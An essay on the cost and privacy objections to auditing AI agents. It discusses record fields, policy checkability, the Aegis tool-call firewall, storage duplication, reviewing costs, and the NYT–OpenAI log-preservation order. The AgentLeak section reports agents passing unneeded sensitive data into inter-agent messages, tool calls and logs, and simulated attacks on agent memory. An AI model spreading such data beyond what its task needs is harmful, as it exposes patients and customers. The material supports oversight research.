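# Cost and Privacy Objections to Auditing AI Agents, and the Record Designs That Answer Them

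## What an audit needs from an agent's records

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can take actions as well as answer questions. It acts by calling *tools*, which are other pieces of software, such as a database query, an email client or a payment service. Companies let agents write to customers, change records and spend money, often without a person watching each step. When a customer complains or money goes missing, somebody has to audit the agent by working out what it did and whether it broke a rule, and the quality of that audit is limited by the quality of the records.

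Someone must build an agent's logging system, then store and read the logs, and the logs of an agent that handles customer files tend to fill up with customers' data. Critics therefore object that auditing agents is too expensive, too intrusive, or both. Meanwhile, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging of events, with duties that start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. But as Zhao (2026) observes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the article does not specify which records would settle a given claim about an agent. Much of the dispute over cost and privacy comes from that gap, because an operator who does not know which records matter will either keep everything or keep the wrong things.

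### Runs, records and a disputed email

An *agent run* is one execution of an agent on one task. It consists of model calls, tool calls, approvals by people, and hand-offs to other agents. In a model call, the software sends text to the language model and gets back text or a request to use a tool. The organisation that deploys the agent, its *operator*, normally keeps the records. An *audit record* is the stored evidence that an auditor later uses to judge a run.

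*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on what makes agents answerable for their actions, defines a run as a sequence of steps, each with a type, an input, an output, a time and a context, such as whether an approval was in force. An audit record is a sequence of entries together with whatever protects them from tampering. Each entry covers one or more steps and holds only the fields somebody chose to write down. An auditor can know only what all the entries together preserve about a step, so a recipient's address that is missing from the agent's own log may still be in the mail server's.

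Take a case close to the one that runs through their paper. An employee asks an agent to send an outside consultant a summary of late payments. The agent reads customer records from a database, drafts an email, attaches a spreadsheet and sends both. The next day the consultant writes back that the email disclosed too much. A full record of the run would hold roughly these fields:

| Event | Metadata | Payload |
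|---|---|---|
| Employee's request | Who asked, through which channel, time, run identifier | Text of the request |
| Database query | Tool, account, time, number of rows, a label marking the data as protected | The query and the rows it returned |
| Model call that drafts the email | Model and version, time, length | Instructions and data sent to the model, and the draft |
| Sanitising step, if there was one | Tool and version, time, which data it worked on | Text before and after |
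| Approval or refusal | Who decided, time, decision, recipient and file it covered | The message and file the approver saw |
| Sending | Sending account, time, recipient, fingerprint of the attachment, delivery status | Body of the email and the attachment itself |

*Metadata* is information about an event, and *payload* is the event's content. The two can overlap, since a recipient's address describes an email and also names a person, but they are useful for answering different questions. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted faults in synthetic data-processing workflows and tested which ones a diagnostic program could detect. From metadata alone, the program caught 115 of 120 structural faults, such as an incomplete scan of a table. It caught none of the 60 faults in which a workflow used the wrong customer's records or mixed several customers' records together,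 because detecting these requires comparing the owner of the records with the customer in the request. These were scripted workflows with invented customers, so the proportions may not carry over to a real deployment, but the reason for the difference should, since counts and timestamps don't identify whose data the agent was holding.

Work on reconstructing runs after an incident recommends much the same records. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) recommends keeping the original tool calls and their results, their order, the authentic request, the account that acted, and the links that tie an identifier in one entry to the record it refers to. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists rejected approvals, exceptions to policy, and privileged tool calls among the events an operator should always capture, so the approval row in the table has room for a refusal. The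 refusal would be the most important entry in the log if, for example, a manager turned down the email at noon and the agent sent it at one o'clock.

Proposed minimum records contain much less. One draft at the IETF, the body that writes the internet's technical standards, calls for the agent's identifier, the person it acts for, the tool or resource, the action requested, the decision to authorise it, a time, an identifier that links related entries, the agent's risk state, and any revocation of its permissions. Zhao points out that this list includes the action but omits the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient. An auditor with only those fields could tell that the agent had authority to send an email at a certain time, but not who would receive it.

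### Accountability and its five conditions

Nian and colleagues distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. *Accountability* is the ability to determine whether an agent complied with policy and to assign responsibility for what it did. *Auditability* is the property of a system that makes accountability possible. *Auditing* is the process of reconstructing behaviour from trustworthy evidence. The system therefore has to be auditable while the agent is running, because hiring a better auditor later cannot make up for poor instrumentation.

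The definition of accountability in *Auditable Agents* is weaker than the usual one. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) requires identifiable actors, a procedure through which others can question them, and the possibility of consequences, all supported by records. An operator with perfect logs that no outsider may demand to see could meet the first definition but not the second. The weaker definition is still enough for working out what a record must contain, since a regulator or a court with real powers would also need to establish what happened.

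Nian and colleagues define auditability as five conditions and hold that a defensible verdict needs all of them. *Action recoverability* means that an auditor can tell from the record what the agent did. They measure it by coverage, the share of policy-relevant steps that left any trace in the record, and fidelity, the share of the necessary fields that survive for those recorded steps. A log that names every tool call but omits the arguments has full coverage and close to zero fidelity. In the email case, it would show that the agent used the email tool but nothing about what it sent.

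*Lifecycle coverage* concerns which phases of a run are recorded. A good record shows blocked calls, retries, approvals and hand-offs as well as the path that succeeded. A single percentage can mislead here too, because a record that covers nine phases out of ten may have missed one step or a thousand. The framework therefore also counts how much of the run was not recorded.

*Policy checkability* means that the recorded fields are enough to decide whether the agent followed a stated rule. Cost and privacy affect this condition most. *Responsibility attribution* means that the record traces each step from the component that carried it out, through any agents that delegated the work, to the person on whose behalf the component acted. *Evidence integrity* means that nobody has altered the entries since their creation. The framework grades it from no protection to cryptographic signatures. Integrity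 does not cover whether every event was recorded.

Nobody has proved that these five are enough. Nian and colleagues argue informally that they are, but allow that future kinds of agent might require a sixth. They define a run as auditable relative to a set of policies, a record, and minimum scores that the operator picks for each condition, but they give no guidance on where to set those scores. This matters for the dispute about cost because the definition doesn't require the full record in the table above, and a much smaller one may be enough for a particular set of policies.

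### Three policies and three verdicts

Suppose that the operator in the email case has three policies in force:

- P1: every external email needs prior approval of its recipient and its attachment.
- P2: no external call may follow access to protected data unless a sanitising step comes in between.
- P3: the email must not reveal information that identifies a customer.

In the framework, checking a policy against a record gives one of three verdicts: *comply*, *violate* or *undecidable*. The verdict is undecidable when the record lacks a field that the policy depends on, and Nian and colleagues prove that no amount of other logging can make up for the missing field. They score a record by the share of policies that can be decided from it. If the operator has lost only its approval log, P1 is undecidable but P2 can still be decided, so the record scores one half over those two policies.

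P1 is a *structural policy*, a rule that a machine can check from recorded fields. The program finds the sending event, reads the recipient and the attachment's *hash* (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes), and looks for an earlier approval with the same recipient and hash. Zhao, in a sequel to *Auditable Agents* with several of the same authors, applies a very similar rule to constructed log entries. One entry lists the agent and its version, the user it acted for, the email tool, the recipient, the attachment's hash, the time, and the number of a *grant*, a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. The server's log shows that the user approved that grant a few seconds before the agent sent the email, and the mail gateway's log shows a delivery with a matching recipient and hash. The email therefore complied with the rule, and the check did not involve reading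 it.

Two of the other entries show why a third verdict is necessary. In one, the agent's chat window logged a confirmation click, but the authorization server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no grant for the email. This is a violation, because the rule requires a grant and a click in the agent's own interface is not one. In the other, the operator lost an hour of the server's log in a storage migration, and no surviving record contains a grant. Zhao calls this email undecidable and treats the lost log as a separate finding. Reporting a violation would be a mistake, because a grant may have been issued and its record lost. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* extends the scheme from single actions to claims about many actions, such as "a person approves every external email", which it classes as supported, contradicted or undecidable. Zhao also proves that a record written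 only by the audited party cannot show that nothing was left out. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what decision records must preserve, relies on that result.

P2 is also structural. The checker needs the label that marks the database rows as protected, the sanitising event, the external call, and their order. With those fields it can establish that a sanitising step ran before the email left, but not that the step worked. If the sanitiser removed names and account numbers but missed a home address, P2 would still return "comply".

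Checking P3 requires a judgement about meaning. Even if the spreadsheet contained no names, one line might read "bakery, north island, ninety days overdue". If the island has only one bakery, that line identifies the customer, but only to someone who knows the place. Whether the email broke P3 therefore depends partly on what the consultant already knew, which no log field records. Nian and colleagues restrict their formal results to structural policies and list rules of this kind as an open research problem. Zhao also lists this rule among the matters that record fields cannot capture.

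A person can still form a view on P3 by reading the email and the attachment, perhaps alongside the customer records to see whom a line might fit. The consultant's complaint that the email disclosed too much is about P3, so it could be justified even if P1 and P2 both came out as "comply". P3 is meant to protect customers, yet auditing it requires an outsider to look at the most customer data.

### The objection and the reply

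*Auditable Agents* contains its own version of the case against all this record-keeping, namely that auditability is too costly or too invasive. Nian and colleagues grant that badly designed evidence can be both. Their answer is to design it better, and they name six techniques:

- selective recording, which keeps only some events, fields or runs by a rule fixed in advance;
- policy-scoped schemas, lists of fields for each event that the operator derives from the policies it has to check;
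- redaction, which removes sensitive content or puts a placeholder in its stead;
- encryption of the records;
- hashed summaries, short fingerprints that let an auditor verify a body of data;
- metadata-light recovery, which works out who did what from surviving outputs when the ordinary logs are missing or stripped.

They support this with two measurements, both on tools that some of them built. Aegis, a checkpoint that inspects each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record of it, added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call. A method for tracing text back to the agent that produced it still partly worked after the experimenters had removed the identifying logs. The delay is evidence about one kind of cost, but not about privacy. If anything, Aegis strengthens the privacy objection, since it stores the full arguments and output of every call it intercepts, including the customer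 rows and the spreadsheet in the email case.

The paper's limitations section is more cautious than its reply to the critics. Nian and colleagues accept there that comprehensive records can conflict with data minimisation, the principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that an organisation should hold no more personal data than its purpose requires. They describe selective recording, controlled access, redaction and cryptographic commitments (which fix what a piece of data was without revealing it) as plausible directions, but concede that they have not established which privacy-preserving mechanisms keep a record faithful enough for an audit.

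That concession considerably weakens the reply, which claims that the six techniques reduce cost while preserving accountability, because it leaves open whether accountability survives them. The sequel does not settle this. Zhao sets privacy and data minimisation outside its scope, apart from advising that any second, independent log should hold only the fields the decision rule needs, under limits on access and retention. Xu and colleagues have since begun to test part of the question by scoring the same exported record twice, once for the repairs it still allows and once for the identities an attacker can extract from it. Their experiments cover redaction, pseudonyms and recorded comparisons, but not encrypted records or recovery from missing logs.

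## The objection from cost

The argument that audit records cost too much runs roughly as follows.

1. An audit needs detailed records of every step the agent took.
2. Those records slow the agent down, fill disks, take engineers' time to set up and take reviewers' time to read.
3. The costs grow with every run, while auditors will only ever look at a few runs.
4. So the records cost more than they are worth.

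Nian and colleagues, in *Auditable Agents*, attribute the objection to an imagined sceptical reviewer and cite nobody who holds it, so the argument has to be reconstructed. Researchers who work on agent logs do concede parts of it. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and concluded that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. An operator could therefore pay for detailed logs and still be unable to answer an auditor's question.

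An audit doesn't always need every step in detail, since the policies in force may call for only a few fields. But some operators will keep everything because they can't predict which questions will come up, and the cost objection should be answered for them too. This section therefore mostly discusses the costs of full records.

### Delay

The best-known measurement of delay comes from Aegis, the firewall that Nian and colleagues cite in their reply. When the model calls a tool, Aegis suspends the agent and extracts text nested up to 32 levels deep in the call's arguments. It compares that text with 22 patterns typical of attacks and checks the call against the operator's policies. Then it allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for a person to decide.

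Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, measured the 8.3-millisecond median by timing this process on 1,000 consecutive tool calls. The delay was 14.7 milliseconds at the 95th percentile and 23.1 at the 99th, though a chart in the same paper gives slightly different values for all three figures (8.1, 16.1 and 20.8). They say a typical model call takes between one and thirty seconds, so the median delay is less than 1% of even the fastest of these.

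Aegis works with 14 agent frameworks, the software libraries that developers use to build agents. It blocked all 48 attacks in a set that Yuan and colleagues assembled and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Its 8.3-millisecond delay covers both blocking attacks and keeping a record, so auditing accounts for only part of it. An operator who wants a firewall anyway gets the record for little extra delay.

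There are three reasons to be careful with the figure. Aegis shares two authors with *Auditable Agents*, whose limitations section calls for independent replication. The test ran calls one at a time on a local deployment, so it doesn't show what happens when thousands of agents call a remote firewall at once. Yuan and colleagues list extraction, the round trip to the firewall, classification and policy evaluation as part of the measured time, but they don't list signing the record or writing it to disk.

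The missing steps probably add little time. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across several organisations, reports that all the signature and hash checks on a request with one tool call take about 174 microseconds, though again without a test under heavy load. There is also some evidence from outside the Aegis group. Microsoft's *Securing MCP: A Control Plane for Agent Tool Execution* describes a similar checkpoint for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to software. In Microsoft's internal tests, evaluating typical policies took less than a millisecond per call. Microsoft was measuring its own product, and the figure covers only the policy check, but it also suggests that the delay is small.

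Waiting for a person to approve a call takes far longer. When Aegis holds a call for approval, the agent waits while Aegis checks for an answer every two seconds, for up to five minutes. Suppose an operator sends every flagged call to a reviewer who takes a minute to respond, and the firewall wrongly flags 1.2% of harmless calls. These mistakes alone would add an average of 0.72 seconds to each harmless call, almost 90 times the firewall's own median delay. But this delay comes from the approval policy and would occur even if the operator kept no records.

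So delay is a weak objection to auditing. A recorder that doesn't need to block anything could avoid most of this small delay by writing its entries while the tool is running.

### Storage

The case against the records is much stronger for storage. In *The Hidden Footprint*, Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026) measured what eight agent frameworks leave on disk after a run. They gave each framework the same model, tools and tasks, and configured it as its documentation recommends for sessions that must survive a restart. Every run started in a fresh, isolated environment, so the researchers could attribute any change in the files to the run.

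In the main test, the agent had to answer five questions in a row by finding codes hidden in ten documents of about 60 kilobytes each. Yu and colleagues ran ten such tasks three times on each framework. With five of the frameworks, the agent answered every question correctly and saved between 0.32 megabytes (CrewAI) and 5.10 megabytes (LangGraph) of data per task, a 15.7-fold difference. With a sixth, SmolAgents, the agent also answered every question correctly but saved no data.

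CrewAI's and LangGraph's files are not quite comparable. LangGraph's files let someone reconstruct what the model saw at each step and let a new process resume the session, while CrewAI's allow neither. That is a large difference for an auditor. But leaving CrewAI out hardly narrows the spread, because the OpenAI Agents SDK also allows both and needs only 0.33 megabytes. Most of LangGraph's extra data therefore can't be necessary for a reconstructable history.

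#### Why copies dominate

Most of the extra data is repetition. A language model has no memory between calls, so the framework resends the conversation so far each time, including the documents the agent has read. Some frameworks also save that whole conversation to disk at every step, so a document read in step 3 is saved again, unchanged, at every later step.

The effect grows quickly in long runs. Suppose that each round of work adds *m* bytes to the conversation and the framework saves the entire conversation after each round. After *T* rounds it has written

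*m* + 2*m* + 3*m* + … + *Tm* = *m* × *T*(*T* + 1) / 2

bytes. Doubling the number of rounds therefore roughly quadruples the storage. Yu and colleagues tested this with an agent that reread a 2-kilobyte status file for 200 rounds. The agent took in about 400 kilobytes of text, and the formula predicts about 40 megabytes on disk. LangGraph left 323 megabytes. It saves a checkpoint at each step of its workflow, which can mean several per round, and this probably explains part of the gap.

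Frameworks that limited what they saved in each round had stored 1.4 to 36.4 megabytes after the same 200 rounds. For the three that saved the full history, doubling the rounds multiplied storage by 3.3 to 3.9 on the fitted curves. Yu and colleagues warn against treating this as a law, because they measured only four run lengths and LangGraph's growth slowed after 100 rounds.

To test whether the frameworks differ only because they lead the agent to behave differently, the researchers replayed one scripted run, with identical file contents and an identical answer, through the seven frameworks that save data. The saved files still differed in size by a factor of 6.7, so the way a framework writes its records greatly affects their size even when the agent does the same thing.

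Real deployments can produce more data than the tests. Yu and colleagues found that a single task left 131 megabytes of data in a deployment that prepares supply-chain quotations. The documents it delivered took up 2.6 megabytes, and the framework's own traces, logs and histories took up 79. Most of the rest was copies of the input files. The task was an extreme case, since the median among the eight tasks they examined was 715 kilobytes. The deployment ran on InfiAgent, which the study's first author helped to build, so the researchers were reporting a problem with their own software.

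Some designs store more data when an agent is long-lived. When LangGraph ran ten identical tasks in one continuing conversation, it stored 95.2 megabytes, compared with 5.8 megabytes when it ran them in separate conversations. The objector is right that storage costs grow with use, and with these settings they can grow faster than use.

#### Keeping each piece once

The obvious remedy is to save each piece of data only once. A *content-addressed store* does this by filing each piece under its hash. Before saving a piece, the software computes its hash and checks whether the store already has an entry under it. If so, it writes only a short reference to that entry. In the email case, the customer rows would appear in the query result and in every later model call, but the store would hold one copy and the log would hold several references to it.

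Yu and colleagues wrote such a tool in about 300 lines of code and ran it on the files from 70 runs. It moved each piece of text or data larger than a kilobyte into a compressed store and left a reference and a short preview in its place. This shrank the saved data by a factor of 4.8 to 32.7, depending on the framework. LangGraph's data fell from 5.10 megabytes per task to 0.50, and AutoGen's fell from 2.49 to 0.07. AutoGen had the largest reduction because it writes the same messages to both an event log and a series of snapshots.

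They then reversed the process and compared the restored files with the originals. All 310 files passed, though for databases the check compared table contents, not every byte. The restored files also allowed as much reconstruction as before. This is good evidence that the savings come from removing copies and that none of the conversation is lost.

Passing these checks means that the operator can recover whatever the framework saved, but not that the framework saved what an auditor needs. The study's measure of reconstruction covers the conversation between the model and its tools, so a framework could get a perfect score without recording who approved the email.

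Ordinary compression would shrink the files further, to roughly 0.04 megabytes per task for LangGraph. But an auditor who wants one run out of thousands would have to unpack the whole archive to read it. An operator could reasonably use the content-addressed store for recent runs and compressed archives for old ones.

Another option is to keep only the latest snapshot of the conversation. With this setting, LlamaIndex left 645 kilobytes after the 200-round loop, compared with about 56 megabytes when it kept every snapshot. This suits an operator who only wants to resume interrupted work. It is riskier for an audit, because if the software shortened or rewrote the conversation during a run, the earlier version would be gone.

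Operators may not notice how much duplication they have, because identical passages don't look identical on disk. Databases split long texts across fixed-size pages, and the common JSON format changes how some characters are written. Yu and colleagues found almost no repeated blocks when they searched LangGraph's raw files, but after extracting the text, they found that the average piece appeared about twelve times.

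Even so, they worry less about the price of disks than about having to govern the stored data and eventually delete it. A content-addressed store saves disk space but makes deletion harder, because several runs may point to the same piece. Deleting one run's record doesn't delete the piece, so the software needs extra engineering to track when the last reference disappears. Their tool doesn't do this.

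### Engineering

I know of no good measurement of what it costs to build and maintain an agent's logging.

Yuan and colleagues report that a developer can add Aegis to a Python agent with two lines of code, but they give no figures for the work that follows, such as writing policies and handling false alarms. All six false alarms in their test came from legitimate database queries containing an "or" condition, and the suggested fix is a separate exception for each tool affected. Aegis also covers only the calls that pass through the software it has modified. If an agent can reach an old billing system by another route, the operator has to connect that route or accept a gap in the record.

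Storing the results in a usable form is also hard. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, point out that an agent handling a loan application might make hundreds of calls across several sub-agents, and they describe storing, indexing and retrieving such data in enough detail for debugging as a research problem. Companies have begun to adopt shared formats for agent logs, which should reduce custom work.

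In a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, cited by Wang and colleagues, 74% of firms expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, but only 21% said they had a mature model for governing them. The gap could exist because the engineering is expensive or because most firms haven't tried yet.

Operators pay most engineering costs up front, unlike storage costs. A firm that builds a logging system for a thousand runs a day can probably use it for ten thousand with modest changes, so the engineering cost per run falls as use grows. The claim that costs rise with every run is therefore wrong about engineering, although a small firm with one rarely used agent has few runs over which to spread the cost.

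### Reading

A record helps an auditor only if a person or program reads it. Huo and colleagues note that the record of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, the units of text that language models process, and that most of it is irrelevant to any given failure. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so a person reading 250 words a minute would need about five hours to read 100,000 tokens of ordinary prose.

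In practice, reviewers skim. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of agents in industrial workflows, people spent 8 to 12 minutes on each run looking for fabricated information. Reviewers in *Counsel* (2026) took about 20 minutes per run on customer-service tasks and 30 on data-analysis tasks, even though a language model had already flagged the errors they were judging.

*MAADBench* (2026) prices labelling time at $20 an hour. Experts spent 84.3 hours labelling the 184 runs in one existing set, which gives an estimate of $9.20 per run. The estimate for another set is $38 per run. A qualified auditor would charge several times that wage.

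Longer tasks can take hours to review. For *AgentHorizon* (2026), a company reported an average of 3.15 hours of review for each of 850 recordings of long computer tasks. The comparison with an audit is loose, because the recordings showed people rather than agents and the reviewers were checking material for a benchmark. But the whole project took 6,077 hours against an estimate of 1,960, partly because the organisers added rounds of review. An operator budgeting for audits could easily underestimate the hours in the same way.

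One reading may also not be enough. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), computer science students read the records of failed runs and marked the step that caused the failure. When two students read the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their answers were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. Finding a root cause is harder than checking whether an approval exists, so these figures are close to a worst case. Still, they suggest that the operator should pay for at least two readers when much depends on identifying the cause of a failure.

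Language models read much more cheaply. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) compares two automatic evaluators on the same set of runs. The heavier one, AgentRx, read about 54,000 tokens and took about two and a half minutes per run on the longer tasks. It cost $2.46 for the whole set, or about three cents per run, since the reported times and prices imply 73 runs. The lighter evaluator read about a fifth as much text per run on those tasks, and with the cheapest model it cost 11 cents for the whole set, less than a fifth of a cent per run.

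Having a language model read agent runs can exhaust a budget, even if each reading is cheap. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an audit in which a language model read each run from start to finish and filled in a detailed form about what went wrong. The budget ran out after 96 runs, with part of the collection still unread. The model rated its confidence as high for only 38 of those 96.

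How much reading an audit requires depends on the policy. A program can check a structural policy on every run at almost no cost, so the operator needs to pay readers only when a policy depends on what a text means. Shorter records would also reduce the reading, provided they kept the fields the audit needs.

Delay and storage add to the cost of every run, but the operator pays for human reading, the most expensive item, only on runs that somebody examines. If auditors look at only a few runs, as the objector says, the operator rarely has to pay for that reading.

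### A worked example

An operator's agents might complete 10,000 tasks a day, with 20 tool calls in each. The table shows the delay and storage if the firewall adds 8.3 milliseconds to each call and the framework stores as much data per task as LangGraph did in the main test. It includes two alternatives for the storage.

| Cost | Per task | Per day | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 0.17 seconds | 28 minutes across all tasks | Nothing carried over |
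| Storage, default settings | 5.10 MB | 51 GB | 18.6 TB |
| Storage, each distinct piece kept once | 0.50 MB | 5 GB | 1.8 TB |
| Storage, newest snapshot only | 0.31 MB | 3.1 GB | 1.1 TB |

Each task finishes a sixth of a second later, and this delay does not accumulate from day to day. Storage does accumulate, because the operator still holds January's records in December. If a gigabyte costs two cents a month, an assumption in line with ordinary cloud prices, storage under the default settings costs about $2,200 over the first year. After that, it costs about $4,500 a year if the operator deletes everything older than a year, and the annual cost keeps rising if the operator never deletes anything. Storing each distinct piece only once would cut these amounts by about 90%.

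Suppose auditors read ten runs a day, or one in a thousand, and spend 25 minutes on each. That takes a little over four hours a day and, at $20 an hour, costs about $30,000 a year, nearly fourteen times the cost of storing all the runs for the first year. Having a language model read every run would cost about $123,000 a year with the heavier evaluator and about $5,400 with the lighter one. The prices come from a small set of benchmark runs, so costs in a real deployment could differ considerably.

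Storage costs matter more for agents that record more data per round. The quotation system that Yu and colleagues studied had accumulated about 56 gigabytes over roughly 1,000 rounds of work, according to its operator. At 10,000 rounds a day, that rate would fill 204 terabytes in a year and cost about $24,500 in the first year. That is not far below the cost of the human reading, so removing the copies is worthwhile for an operator like this.

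With the default settings, storage and human reading together cost about $33,000 in the first year, or just under one cent per task. This excludes engineering, and one full-time engineer would probably cost more than storage and reading combined. Whether the total is worth paying depends on the value of the audits, which neither the objection nor the reply in *Auditable Agents* estimates. The operator in the example would break even if the records saved it the cost of one $33,000 dispute a year, plus whatever it spent on engineers.

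Records are also useful outside audits. Yu and colleagues found that agents on short tasks did equally well with saving turned off, which supports the objector, but those agents couldn't resume after a crash, and nobody could replay what they had done. Developers need the same records to find out why an agent failed. The operator can't save money by recording only the runs that somebody will later dispute, because when the agent sends the email, nobody knows that the consultant will complain.

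The cost objection holds in some cases. An agent that summarises public web pages for its operator's staff, spends no money and contacts nobody is unlikely to cause a dispute worth thousands of dollars, so its operator can reasonably keep very few records. The objection is weaker for an agent that sends customers' data to outsiders, because a single bad email could cost more than keeping records for a year.

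## The objection from privacy

The records most worth paying for are those of agents that handle other people's data, and these are also the records that carry the greatest risk to privacy. The argument against keeping them has four premises:

1. A record detailed enough for an audit contains personal data and business secrets.
2. Storing the record exposes the people in it to hackers, dishonest insiders, court orders and surveillance.
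3. Data-protection law requires organisations to hold no more personal data than they need, and to delete it when the need has passed.
4. The people in the record gain nothing from it that makes up for the exposure.

The critics conclude that operators should not keep full audit records. The last premise is easy to leave unstated, but the conclusion depends on it, because people may reasonably accept some exposure in return for something they value.

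### Whose data the record holds

The agent's user is an employee in the email case, but in a consumer product it would be a customer, whose instructions to the agent can be very revealing. Users at least know that they are using an agent, and can sometimes change a setting or choose another product.

The customers whose payments were late have no such choice. They have the strongest claim to privacy of anyone in the record, because it is full of their details even though they never dealt with the agent and probably don't know it exists.

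The record also describes workers, such as the manager who approved or refused the email. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) that every consequential action by an agent should be traceable to a person. A record that meets this standard necessarily documents employees' behaviour, and an employer could use it to count how many approvals each manager handles in an hour. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) cites research by Chappidi and colleagues showing that keeping records for accountability can raise worries about surveillance and provoke resistance. Workers could also be blamed for more than the record proves. Zhao warns that a logged confirmation shows that somebody clicked under a certain account, but not what that person understood or intended.

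Finally, the record may contain the operator's own secrets. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for working out which agent caused a failure, treats the inputs and outputs of each step as essential evidence but notes that they can expose proprietary logic as well as private information. In the email case, they would include the firm's instructions to its model and perhaps its rules for chasing debts. The operator has a real interest in keeping these secret, which is a reason for auditors to sign confidentiality agreements, but that interest should carry less weight against an auditor because the operator is the party under audit.

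A record without payloads would omit most of the sensitive material but would still contain personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, which includes a log entry showing only which employee emailed whom. The premise that audit records contain personal data is therefore true of nearly every useful record. How much harm the data could do depends mostly on the payloads, which an auditor needs to check rules about meaning, such as the ban on identifying customers.

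### What agents put in their logs

Agents also spread sensitive data further than their tasks require, and a faithful record captures all of it. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured this with 1,000 invented tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each task came with a set of sensitive fields, typically 29, and the agents needed about three of them. An agent booking a follow-up appointment, for example, needs the patient's name and preferences but not the diagnosis. The researchers ran the tasks on five language models, first with one agent and then with two, and searched the results for fields that the task did not require.

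With two agents, the final answer contained unneeded sensitive data in 27.2% of runs, while the messages between the agents contained it in 68.8%. In 41.7% of runs, the final answer was clean but the messages or the agents' shared memory were not. The paper describes the 41.7% as the share of violations that a check of final answers would miss, but it is a share of all runs. Among the runs that leaked anywhere, about 60% had a clean final answer, so the paper understates how often such a check would miss a leak.

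A smaller test, with 100 tasks per model, looked at logs directly. All five models put unneeded sensitive data into both their tool calls and their logs more than 60% of the time, although their final answers almost never contained any. Claude 3.5 Sonnet put such data into its tool calls in 74% of tasks and into its logs in 85%. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the higher rate in logs to the model's written reasoning, which is logged even when the model decides not to pass the data on. An operator who stores that reasoning may therefore keep a patient's diagnosis that the agent never sent to anyone.

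El Yagoubi and colleagues measured sharing beyond what the task required, which is not necessarily a breach. A "leak" in this benchmark can be a message between two agents inside the same firm that no outsider sees. The researchers also set stricter limits for logs than for messages, so a log can count as leaking data that an agent legitimately needed. They tested 2024 models on synthetic tasks, so current agents on real work may behave differently.

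The rates also depend heavily on the set-up. In the main test, agents that were not under attack leaked through their messages in 69.3% of runs. In a separate test of four popular frameworks, also without attacks, the rate was between 28% and 35%. The paper attributes the gap to attacks in the main test, but the attacked runs there leaked about as often as the others, so something else must explain it.

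El Yagoubi and colleagues also built a filter that removed unneeded fields from messages and shared memory, and tested it on 120 tasks. Leakage through these channels fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. In another 50 tasks, settings that stopped agents from sharing any sensitive data cut completion to between 35% and 65%. A filter that only looks for patterns such as card numbers would not be enough, because 184 of the 226 leaks that the researchers classified by type were paraphrases, such as a mention of diabetes treatment in place of the diagnostic code.

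This remedy matters for audits because it changes what the agents do while keeping the log accurate. If one agent never sends the medical history to another, the record of their messages can be complete without containing it.

### What can happen to a stored record

An audit log carries the same risks as any other store of customer data, and two features make them worse. It gathers data from several systems with different access rules, so an engineer who isn't allowed to open the customer database might still read customers' details in the agent's log. It can also hold many copies of the same passage, as LangGraph's files did, so an operator has to find every copy to delete the data.

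*AgentLeak* included simulated attacks on agents' memory and logs, and 79.6% of 255 attempts succeeded. But an attack counted as a success if sensitive data leaked through any channel, which also happened in most runs without an attack. The result is better evidence of how much sensitive data is exposed without an attack than of how much more an attack would expose.

One well-documented case of legal compulsion concerns chat logs rather than agents' records. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to build their AI systems, and other news organisations joined in. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The software developer Simon Willison noted in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered supposedly temporary chats.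 It also covered outputs that OpenAI had served to paying customers through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to call its models.

OpenAI objected that the order to preserve user data broke its commitments to users. District Judge Sidney Stein refused to overturn it in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). He accepted the inference that some users would want to delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

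The two sides later agreed to end the duty to preserve most new chats, and it stopped on 26 September 2025 under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI must still keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It must also keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to nearly 90 listed websites, wherever they are based.

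The agreement sets no date for deleting the stored data, and the case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling in November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). A chat that an American user deleted in late May 2025, expecting it to disappear within 30 days, has therefore probably been stored for well over a year.

A court can order an operator to keep records it has promised to delete, so the surest protection is never to store them. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the court order to retain data did not affect business customers with zero-data-retention agreements, because OpenAI never logged their prompts or the model's answers. OpenAI said that under its other terms at the time, it removed API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days and deleted chats within 30 days,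 unless the law required it to keep them. Administrators of enterprise accounts chose their own retention periods.

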